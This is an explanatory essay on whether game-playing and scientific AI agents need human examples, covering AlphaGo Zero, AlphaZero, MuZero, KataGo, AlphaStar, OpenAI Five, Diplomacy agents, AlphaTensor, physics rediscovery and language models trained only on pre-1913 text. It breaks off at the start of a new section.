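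OpenAI's VPT played Minecraft with the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their key presses, then used the recordings to train a network to work out the key presses in online videos. A second network learned to imitate the players in those videos and then improved through RL, until it made a diamond pickaxe, one stage beyond obtaining a diamond, in 2.5% of episodes. With the same rewards but random starting weights, RL achieved almost nothing.

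Dreamer 4 used 2,500 hours of recorded human play in place of practice in the real game. It learned a world model from the recordings, practised only inside that model, and then found diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long test games. This rate isn't comparable with VPT's 2.5%, because the two agents had different goals and time limits. DreamerV3 shows that human examples aren't necessary if an agent has enough practice, convenient controls and rewards along the way.

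### Learning to walk in an hour

Some tasks need little practice, even on real hardware. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley used an earlier Dreamer agent to control a four-legged robot that started on its back, without a simulator or demonstrations. Within about an hour, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk. The researchers then pushed it, and after about ten more minutes it could withstand the pushes or get back on its feet.

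The robot learned quickly in large part because its reward gave it feedback on nearly every movement. It earned more for being upright, then for straightening its legs, then for moving forward. A task with less feedback can take far longer. Wang and colleagues cite a robot hand that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes using a camera.

Game companies also want short training. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, used frequent updates and full resets to train a goalkeeper for a commercial football game. It outperformed the game's existing goalkeeper in less than a day, while a standard algorithm took four days to match the existing one. But the new goalkeeper also learned from recordings of the existing one, so it didn't start from scratch.

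### Where two hours is not enough

Better algorithms have cut the experience needed to learn a typical Atari game by a factor of about 500. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 55 games, including 29 that they hadn't used to develop it. After two hours of play per game, BBF roughly matched DQN after 925 hours, on both the 26 development games and the 29 new ones. The new games were harder for both agents, but BBF's advantage over DQN didn't come from tuning to the development games.

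Agents have made almost no progress on some games, which the averages do not show. In Private Eye, where the player is a detective searching a city for clues, the tester scored 69,571 points, random play 25, BBF 41 and EfficientZero V2 100. In Seaquest, both agents scored less than 5% of the tester's normalised score. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in Freeway, although BBF came close to the tester. The player earns a point in Freeway only when a chicken has crossed the whole road. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that an agent moving at random will almost never get across within the two hours, so it has no reward to learn from.

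Atari 100k leaves out the games that most require exploration. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested agents on ten of the hardest Atari games, with DQN's original budget of 200 million frames. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns its own skills, each lasting many steps. It finds features of the game that change slowly during play, such as which part of the map the agent is in, and trains one skill to increase each feature and another to decrease it. Following such a skill takes the agent much further than random moves would.

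In Private Eye, reaching an important item takes about 600 correct moves in sequence. One of Wayfarer's skills reached it after 6% of training, or about 56 hours of play. Over the ten games, using skills raised the interquartile mean by 44% at the halfway point of training. But Wayfarer finished at 0.65, level with DreamerV3 and well short of the tester, despite about 500 times as much practice as the tester had. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross a deadly puddle and jump over holes, but neither it nor any other agent in the comparison finished with a score above zero.

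## When does learning without human examples beat learning with them?

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random weights, played only against itself and ended up stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo, all of which had learned from human games. This was possible partly because a game of Go always has a winner, even if both players move at random, whereas an agent can play Pitfall! for hundreds of hours without finding a reward. In StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the full version of Diplomacy, researchers either gave their agents more help than AlphaGo Zero had or ended up with agents that played badly among opponents trained on human games.

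### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. From the board position s, it produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v, between −1 and 1. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, training repeats three steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move a with the highest value of

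   Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

   Q is the average result found so far after that move, N(s, a) counts the simulations that have tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have turned out well, and also moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, which then updates Q for every move on the way there.
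2. **Play.** The program turns the number of simulations that tried each move into a set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from them. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. **Training.** The network learns to predict both π and z by minimising

   (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

   plus a small penalty on large weights. The improved network then guides the next searches.

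Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5% because it appears to lose a stone. The search tries the move, finds that it captures a large group ten moves later, and uses 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The move's probability in π is then 60%, so training raises the network's 5% towards that figure, even if the program loses the game. If training used only the final result, it would make all the winner's moves more likely, even the blunders, and all the loser's moves less likely, including this one.

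AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first training run. At a typical 150 moves per game, its searches produced more than 700 million sets of move probabilities. Computing these took over a trillion simulations, each of which relied on the exact rules of Go. The program also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that it could try any legal move.

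### Did human games hold AlphaGo back?

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

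| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above another should win about 75% of their games.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program is strong because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain it. Its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence for this, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. When the researchers trained the old and new designs on the same games, a newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600. For comparison, the final AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee.

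AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the new network design and the same learning algorithm but started from human games. But it also had hand-designed inputs and used fast simulated games to help evaluate positions, so the 89–11 result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games either.

The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted 60.4% of moves correctly in games it hadn't seen. At first it played better than the self-taught network, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves. An agent that imitates experts well can therefore still lose to one trained to win.

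This experiment compares imitation with RL, but it doesn't test whether human games are a good starting point for RL, because the network trained to imitate them never went on to play against itself. If human games do help as a starting point, the benefit in Go was probably small for DeepMind, since the self-taught player made up the difference in less than a day.

### From the rules of Go to a learned model

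AlphaGo Zero trained without human games but still relied on some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules, including which moves were legal and how to score a finished game. The network received the board as a 19 × 19 grid, which suits its convolutional layers. Because a Go position is equivalent after a rotation or reflection, each position provided eight training examples. The designers also tuned the search settings for Go. DeepMind's next two programs did without some of this knowledge.

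| Built-in knowledge | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board laid out as a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal moves in the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for simulating future moves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotations and reflections | Yes | No | No |

AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It makes no use of symmetry, because pawns only move forward and a chess position therefore doesn't mean the same upside down. It also allows for draws. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps, even though symmetry had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as many examples.

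In chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading program with human-designed rules for evaluating positions, by 155 wins to 6 in 1,000 games, with the rest drawn. In shogi, it won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo. In *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Silver describes a chess game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row for a better position. Stockfish rated its own position as easily winning because its human-designed rules undervalued what AlphaZero had gained.

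AlphaZero trained on chess for only nine hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the work, reports that it played 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. The training method carries over to other kinds of game, but the skill does not. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

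MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a learned world model, so its search has no rule for which moves are legal or when the game is over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to turn the board into a representation and update that representation for each imagined move. The representation has to lead to accurate predictions of good moves and the likely result, but it doesn't have to describe the board.

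MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. Its learned model remained as useful as the real rules even when MuZero searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. But MuZero still needed the rules outside the search, because it learned from games in a program that enforced them, listed the legal moves in the current position and scored the result.

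### How much does knowledge of Go save?

KataGo, an open-source Go program, also learned without human games, but its designer gave it more knowledge of Go than AlphaZero had. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF's training took about 74 GPU-years, while KataGo passed ELF's strength after 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less.

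Wu removed each improvement in turn from a two-day training run and estimated how much longer KataGo would need to reach the same strength without it.

| Improvement | Type | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | General | 1.37 |
| Giving neglected moves extra trials, then leaving failed trials out of the training targets | General | 1.25 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | General | 1.60 |
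| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Go-specific | 1.55 |

Multiplying the individual training speedups gives a factor of 3.6 for the general improvements and 2.6 for the Go-specific ones, for a total of 9.1. This leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects that several improvements matter more in longer runs, and that differences in hardware and software also contributed.

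The mixture of searches helps because the network needs many finished games to learn who will win and thorough searches to learn good moves. It needs many games because each provides only one result. KataGo searches thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and learns only from those. It plays the rest quickly, so it finishes more games with the same amount of computation.

Predicting who will own each point helps locate the network's mistakes. If the network misjudges one corner and loses, the result doesn't show where it went wrong, but the final ownership of that corner does. Wu thinks this would also work in other tasks where the result depends on parts that an agent can predict separately. If ownership prediction counts as a general method, general methods account for a factor of 5.9 and knowledge of Go for 1.55.

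The savings may not fully carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that chess may need a different balance between finished games and thoroughly searched positions.

### StarCraft II: starting from human games

StarCraft II also has a clear winner, but each player controls up to hundreds of units at once and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. A search like AlphaGo Zero's starts from a known position, and a StarCraft player doesn't know the full position. DeepMind's AlphaStar used no search, so it lacked the detailed feedback that search gave AlphaGo Zero on every move.

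*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports that about 20 million recorded human games of StarCraft II are publicly available. *StarCraft II* (2017) had already proposed using such recordings as a starting point for RL.

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, as the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes. It then trained on a smaller set of games by much stronger players. The recordings were especially useful for the opening, when there is little fighting to show whether a plan is working.

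AlphaStar then improved through RL in a league, a population of agents that play one another. Some agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the weights learned from human games so they would keep finding different strategies. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft project, did the same. Human play thus continued to shape the agents' opponents long after the initial imitation.

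Imitation alone brought AlphaStar to the game's gold rank, a middling level, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). After RL, it ranked above 99.8% of human players. Each agent had played the equivalent of up to 200 years. Most of AlphaStar's final advantage over people came from RL, but RL started from a policy that could already play reasonably well.

### Dota 2: no human games, but plenty of help

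OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, without human games. It beat the world champions 2–0 in 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe several other forms of help:

- **Extra rewards.** A game lasts about 20,000 of the agent's steps, so a reward for winning alone would be very sparse. Team members who knew the game added rewards for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say these were important for successful training.
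- **Scripts.** Hand-written code decided the order in which characters bought items and learned abilities, and it controlled the courier that delivers items.
- **A smaller game.** The agent used 17 of the 117 characters, and the researchers removed items that let a player control several units at once.
- **Processed observations.** The agent received about 16,000 values describing the game in place of the screen.

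OpenAI Five also won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. That figure includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, and the agent won 99.0% of the games played to the end. Berner and colleagues think the agent could have become stronger if it had learned to do what the scripts did, so the scripts may have shortened training but limited the agent's skill. Even with all this help, training took 180 days spread over ten months.

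### Diplomacy: a winning strategy that depends on the other players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They all choose their moves at the same time, and a player's units can support each other or another player's units. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of moves in a turn.

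Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games or extra rewards. In each position, a network proposes promising combinations of orders. DORA then changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in these proposals and keeps any change that does better. This works far better than trying random combinations. In one position in the paper, only two combinations would save Austria, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries.

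DORA, which learned Diplomacy without human games, was superhuman in a popular two-player version, so a huge number of possible actions doesn't by itself make human examples necessary. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. When six copies of DORA played against one agent trained on human games, that agent did extremely badly. When one copy of DORA played against six of those agents, DORA underperformed.

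Bakhtin and colleagues explain this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right. Agents that practice driving only with one another could settle on either side, and they couldn't learn which side people use by practicing more.

Go and two-player Diplomacy don't have this problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same minimum average result however the opponent plays. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players.

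Human games can supply the missing information. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that searches for strong moves but penalises the agent for straying too far from a model of human play. Agents that use this method can predict human moves at least as accurately as agents that only imitate humans, and they play much better.

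### The conditions for success without examples

**A fast and exact simulator.** AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games because a computer can play Go quickly and apply the rules without error. A robot arm would need more than nine years of nonstop work to make that many one-minute attempts. MuZero learned its own model for planning, but it needed a great many real games to do so.

Learning without human examples requires games with a clear winner, so that the training program can score every game without a person's judgement. The score must also arrive often enough to learn from, or the agent needs another source of feedback. AlphaGo Zero's search provided feedback at every move, and OpenAI Five relied on rewards that people had designed.

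Self-play gives an agent an opponent of its own strength, but the copies may share the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo could defeat it. The paper also puts the training of KataGo's latest networks at more than 15,000 chip-days, about 30 times as much as the original. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, and AlphaStar's exploiters served a similar purpose.

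**The agent doesn't need to share human conventions.** Human Go games are one source of good moves, but an agent can find better ones by itself. In seven-player Diplomacy, human games also show how the other players are likely to behave, which an agent can't discover by playing only against copies of itself.

StarCraft II meets these conditions reasonably well, yet AlphaStar still started from human games. The conditions make it possible to learn without examples, but human games can greatly reduce the exploration an agent needs when it has no search to guide it. DeepMind was able to do without that help in Go.

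## Can an agent rediscover what people already know?

An agent can rediscover a fact only if something it can calculate or observe depends on that fact. AlphaGo Zero found good Go moves by itself because they follow from the rules, but it could not have learned their Japanese names through self-play. Some human knowledge follows from rules, some comes from experiments, and some depends on history or convention.

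| Where the knowledge comes from | Examples | What an isolated agent would need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Go tactics, theorems | The rules and a way to check results | Computing |
| Experiment | Physical laws | Instruments, or someone else's measurements | Observations, which can be slow and expensive |
| History or convention | English, case law, a person's wishes | The people concerned, or their records | Often small with access, but no price is enough without it |

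Many subjects mix knowledge an agent can work out for itself with knowledge it has to get from people. AlphaZero couldn't have discovered the rules of chess, which are a convention, but the tactics follow from those rules. In law, an agent might reason that a drinks company should compensate a customer who finds a snail in her ginger beer, but it couldn't work out that Britain's highest court sided with such a customer in 1932. A robot arm can learn by experiment which grip keeps a cup from spilling, but it has to ask or watch people to learn whether they want tea.

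A convention can be impossible for an agent to rediscover alone, even if it contains very little information. Suppose a language has 1,000 words for 1,000 things, and any word could have gone with any thing. Specifying the right dictionary takes log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,500 bits, or about a kilobyte. A child gets this information from other people's speech, but an isolated agent gets none of it, because every dictionary works equally well when there is nobody to talk to.

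An agent that has the rules of Go, or of a formal branch of mathematics, needs only enough time to calculate what follows from them. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls the obstacle computational irreducibility, meaning that for many systems there is no quicker way to find out what the rules lead to than to apply them step by step.

### Openings and concepts

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero arrived at five common human joseki during training, but later preferred variations that people hadn't known. Such a shift in a much stronger player is good evidence that the older sequences were slightly worse, although self-play can also favour moves that happen to work against the program's current copy.

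The program learned things in a different order from people. According to teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), it learned ladders only late in training. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, and people learn it in their first lessons. It is easy to describe in words but takes dozens of moves to play out, which is probably why it was hard for a program that couldn't use language.

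Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero independently found each of the 12 chess openings people play most often. But playing the same moves as people doesn't show that a program represents the game in human terms. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts inside the network, with help from former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

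They used probes, simple formulas that try to read a concept from a network's internal activity. For a position x, let c(x) be a conventional chess program's score for some concept, such as how safe the king is. Let z(x) be the list of numbers that one layer of AlphaZero's network produces. The probe looks for weights w and a constant b such that

c(x) ≈ w · z(x) + b,

with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. The formula has to be simple, since a powerful enough probe could work out king safety for itself. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw board. For many concepts, the network's activity gave better predictions than the board did, so the network had already done part of the calculation.

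Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run developed in much the same way. At first, material (the total value of each side's pieces) accounted for most of the concepts' power to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only relatively late.

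In early recorded chess games, most people opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular later. AlphaZero instead started by trying every first move and then narrowed its choices.

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. It also finds only concepts that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that people don't have. The researchers kept a concept only if another program could learn it and if an analysis of AlphaZero's games and human games indicated that it was new to people. They made puzzles from these concepts for four top grandmasters, who solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's answers. Four players are too few to measure the size of the benefit, but the result suggests that people can learn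 some of the new concepts AlphaZero found.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices (grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. The reduction compounds for larger matrices, because they can be split into four blocks, and each block can be split into four more. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds of splitting reduce the number of multiplications to (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, of what the usual method needs.

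DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues presented in 2022, adapted AlphaZero to search for such methods. They turned the problem into a single-player game that starts with a cube of zeros and ones recording which products the answer needs. Each move subtracts a pattern that a single multiplication can produce, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Every move loses a point, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. Even for 2 × 2 matrices, a move consists of 12 whole numbers from −2 to 2, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible moves.

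AlphaTensor started without any known method for multiplying matrices. It rediscovered Strassen's method, then found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the 49 needed when Strassen's method is applied twice. The improvement works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor's best method also needed 49.

AlphaTensor's designers supplied the game, the limit to small whole numbers and a network that suited the problem. They also made practice problems by working backwards from random solutions. None of this contained Strassen's method, so AlphaTensor did find it. But the designers knew that eight multiplications wasn't the minimum, which nobody knew before Strassen, and they knew the problem was worth a large search.

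An agent given only the axioms of mathematics wouldn't have this guidance. It could prove theorems forever without reaching the ones in textbooks, because people chose those partly for their usefulness and partly by taste.

### How much do the variables give away?

An agent can't derive physical laws from rules it could know in advance, so it needs data. How hard a law is to find then depends heavily on who chose the measurements.

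*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes how Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from twenty years of Tycho Brahe's observations. One of these laws is that T² is proportional to a³, where T is the length of a planet's year and a is its average distance from the Sun. A program that receives both numbers for each planet could try all 25 formulas of the form Tᵐ ∝ aⁿ with m and n from 1 to 5, and the right one is easy to identify. For Mars, T is 1.88 years and a is 1.52 times the Earth's distance, and both 1.88² and 1.52³ are about 3.5. But Brahe had recorded directions in the sky, so astronomers first had to place the Sun at the centre and convert angles into distances. The program is given the results of that work.

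Real systems get the same help. BBC Science Focus describes a program, built by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University, that learned laws of motion from a swinging pendulum in 2009. It used symbolic regression, which assembles formulas from given variables and operators such as +, × and sine, then keeps and modifies the ones that fit best. The variables largely determined which law it found. With positions and speeds, the program found formulas for energy, and when it also had accelerations, it found equations of motion. Earlier knowledge also shortened the search for a double pendulum, which took 30 to 40 hours from scratch but only 7 or 8 when the program started with pieces of formulas from simpler systems.

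In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues used a program to recover Newton's law of gravity and infer the masses of the planets and moons from 30 years of motion in the solar system. They had built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction, so the only formula the program had to find was the one for the force between two bodies.

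A model with less of this structure did worse, as 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained an AI model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Mullainathan wants researchers to judge such models by the simplicity and range of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

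A program can have that preference from the start. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot-ODE, which uses no neural network and favours equations that describe the data most compactly. It recovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements. Good assumptions can replace a lot of data, as they did for EMPA in video games. But the learner discovers less by itself as the designer supplies more of these assumptions.

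### Codes that nobody else speaks

Agents that communicate with one another can invent their own conventions. In experiments on emergent communication, agents earn a reward for conveying information with symbols that have no meaning at the start.

Kottur and colleagues ran one such experiment in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, from 2017. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. A second agent had to ask questions and then report two of these properties. With 64 symbols, the first agent could give every possible object its own symbol. This worked for familiar objects but mostly failed for new combinations of properties. The agents settled on a code that described each property separately, as human languages do, only after the researchers cut the first agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory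 between questions.

*Anti-efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication* (Chaabouni et al., 2019) reports another difference. People tend to use short words for common things, but these agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs. Nothing in their training favored short messages until the researchers added a penalty for length.

Agents may recover some general features of language if they face the same pressures as people, such as limited memory and the effort of speaking. They won't recover the words people use, just as agents that drive only with one another can't learn which side of the road people drive on. An English speaker could reward the agents for using English words, but then the agents would be learning from a person.

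### A library that stops in 1911

Modern language models are trained on text about relativity, so deriving it would prove little. As a cleaner test, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla described experimental results to the model, such as light knocking electrons out of metal (the photoelectric effect), and asked it to explain them. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the phrasing of old physics books.

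This failure is weak evidence about what AI can discover, because the model had learned little of the science of its time. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared Hla's GPT-1900 with their own TypewriterLM and with talkie, a larger model from Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

| Model | Text up to | Weights (billions) | School science questions answered correctly | Past events described and dated correctly |
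|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | – |

The science questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so guessing gets about 25%. The last column includes only events before each model's cut-off. We wouldn't expect a person with GPT-1900's scores to overturn Newton's physics.

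The training text is part of the difficulty. TypewriterLM had 54 billion tokens and talkie had 260 billion, nearly all transcribed from scanned pages with many misread letters. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Both corpora are also mainly English, whereas Planck and Einstein published their key papers in German. An English-only model would have to discover relativity without much of the literature that Einstein had read.

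The wording of a test also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A historical model that fails a question in modern English may therefore not have understood the question.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python, which the models had never read about. They showed the models a few example programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models solved only a few problems, with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that shifts letters five places forward, and it changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift. Success rose slowly with the amount of training.

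Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that more training wouldn't be enough for a language model to find general relativity. The model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions, he says, but it has no mechanism for inventing those assumptions. Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory, so he couldn't have found it by generalising from many examples. Zahavy proposes world models that can simulate physical situations as a way to provide the missing mechanism.

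The history shows that discovery can require more than fitting data, but it doesn't show that a language model can't meet those other requirements. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. But the AI also combined ideas from the literature, and Erdős had posed the problem, so the case doesn't settle whether AI can choose new premises for physics.

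### How the future gets into old books

A historical test can't show that a model rediscovered something if the answer was in its training text. The model's stated cut-off date does little to rule this out. Ai2, a research institute, describes work showing that this date often doesn't match the information a model has learned. Talkie was supposed to contain no information from after 1930, but it contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

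Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their old books. They also built their tokenizer, the program that splits text into units, from the historical text alone. *SciTBERT* (2026) explains that a tokenizer built from later text may give later technical terms compact units of their own, and so contain hints about the future before the model is trained.

Modern knowledge can also enter when a model is taught to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues took each answer in their training set from a passage written before 1913, and an answer could contain only words from that passage, apart from common function words such as "the".

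They then asked TypewriterLM about 1,168 events after 1913. It correctly described and dated about one of them. By a looser standard that ignored the date, it described about seven, or 0.6%, compared with 20.3% of the events before 1913. If the model recalls what it has read at the same rate for both periods, its training text covers about 3% of the later events, or about 35. The true number could well be higher, since a small amount of leaked text gives the model fewer chances to learn an event than the much larger body of text about earlier events does.

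Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had catalogued under the year each series began. Volumes from decades later therefore passed the filter.

Leaked text can help a model even if it doesn't contain the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that events shape many kinds of later text, so a model can pick up clues without seeing the test question. For example, an astronomy book from the 1920s might discuss a small oddity in Mercury's orbit at length because general relativity had just explained it.

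Such clues are hard to detect in an answer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer as contaminated only if it contains a name that first appeared after the cut-off and that the model couldn't have invented. This avoids treating a correct prediction alone as contamination, but it would also pass a model that was trained on texts about general relativity and described curved spacetime without naming the theory.

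Other tests don't depend on keeping the answer out of the training data. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, although a model may still recognise the problem. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws. A model can't recall these laws because researchers have just made them up. It can still use what it has read about how physicists work, so this tests discovery but not learning from scratch.

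### What would a rediscovery prove?

If the answer hasn't leaked to the learner, a successful rediscovery shows that the learner's data, built-in assumptions and search were enough to reach the result. It doesn't show that the learner could have done so without the testers, who know that an answer exists, which observations matter and when to stop. Hla also gave his model the thought experiment about a person in a falling lift, which had helped lead Einstein to general relativity, and noticing that it mattered was a large part of the original discovery.

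Testers can also help a model when they grade its answers. If a model proposes 1,000 theories and a physicist picks the one that resembles Einstein's, the choice provides at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. Nobody could have chosen this way before 1915, because Einstein's theory wasn't available for comparison.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that if AI can rediscover old theories but can't find comparable new ones, the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test. Another explanation is that the rediscovery tests included help that nobody can give when a theory is still undiscovered.

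Even when an agent can rediscover knowledge perfectly, doing so may be wasteful. A ten-move joseki takes about 85 bits to write down, since each move is one of 361 points, while AlphaGo Zero played millions of games to arrive at its openings. Those games also taught it everything else it knew, and computers can simulate Go easily. But physicists needed a 27-kilometre particle accelerator to measure the mass of the Higgs boson, which is one number in a textbook, and an agent that didn't use the textbook would need an accelerator too. Ineffable Intelligence, a company that plans to have agents rediscover human knowledge, will need physical experiments wherever a simulator can't replace them.

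Rediscovery provides an independent check, and AlphaGo Zero's new joseki show that human experts can be wrong. But checking a result often takes much less work than finding it. Strassen's method fits on a page, and a student can confirm it with a few lines of algebra.

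## How is existing knowledge passed to a new agent?

A book can record a joseki, a standard corner sequence in Go, in one line, but a network that learns from board positions and results can't learn from that text. Someone has to convert the knowledge into a form that training can use, such as an extra reward, a set of recordings, a teacher to imitate or a network that has already learned something similar. Any of these can also pass on mistakes.

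### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

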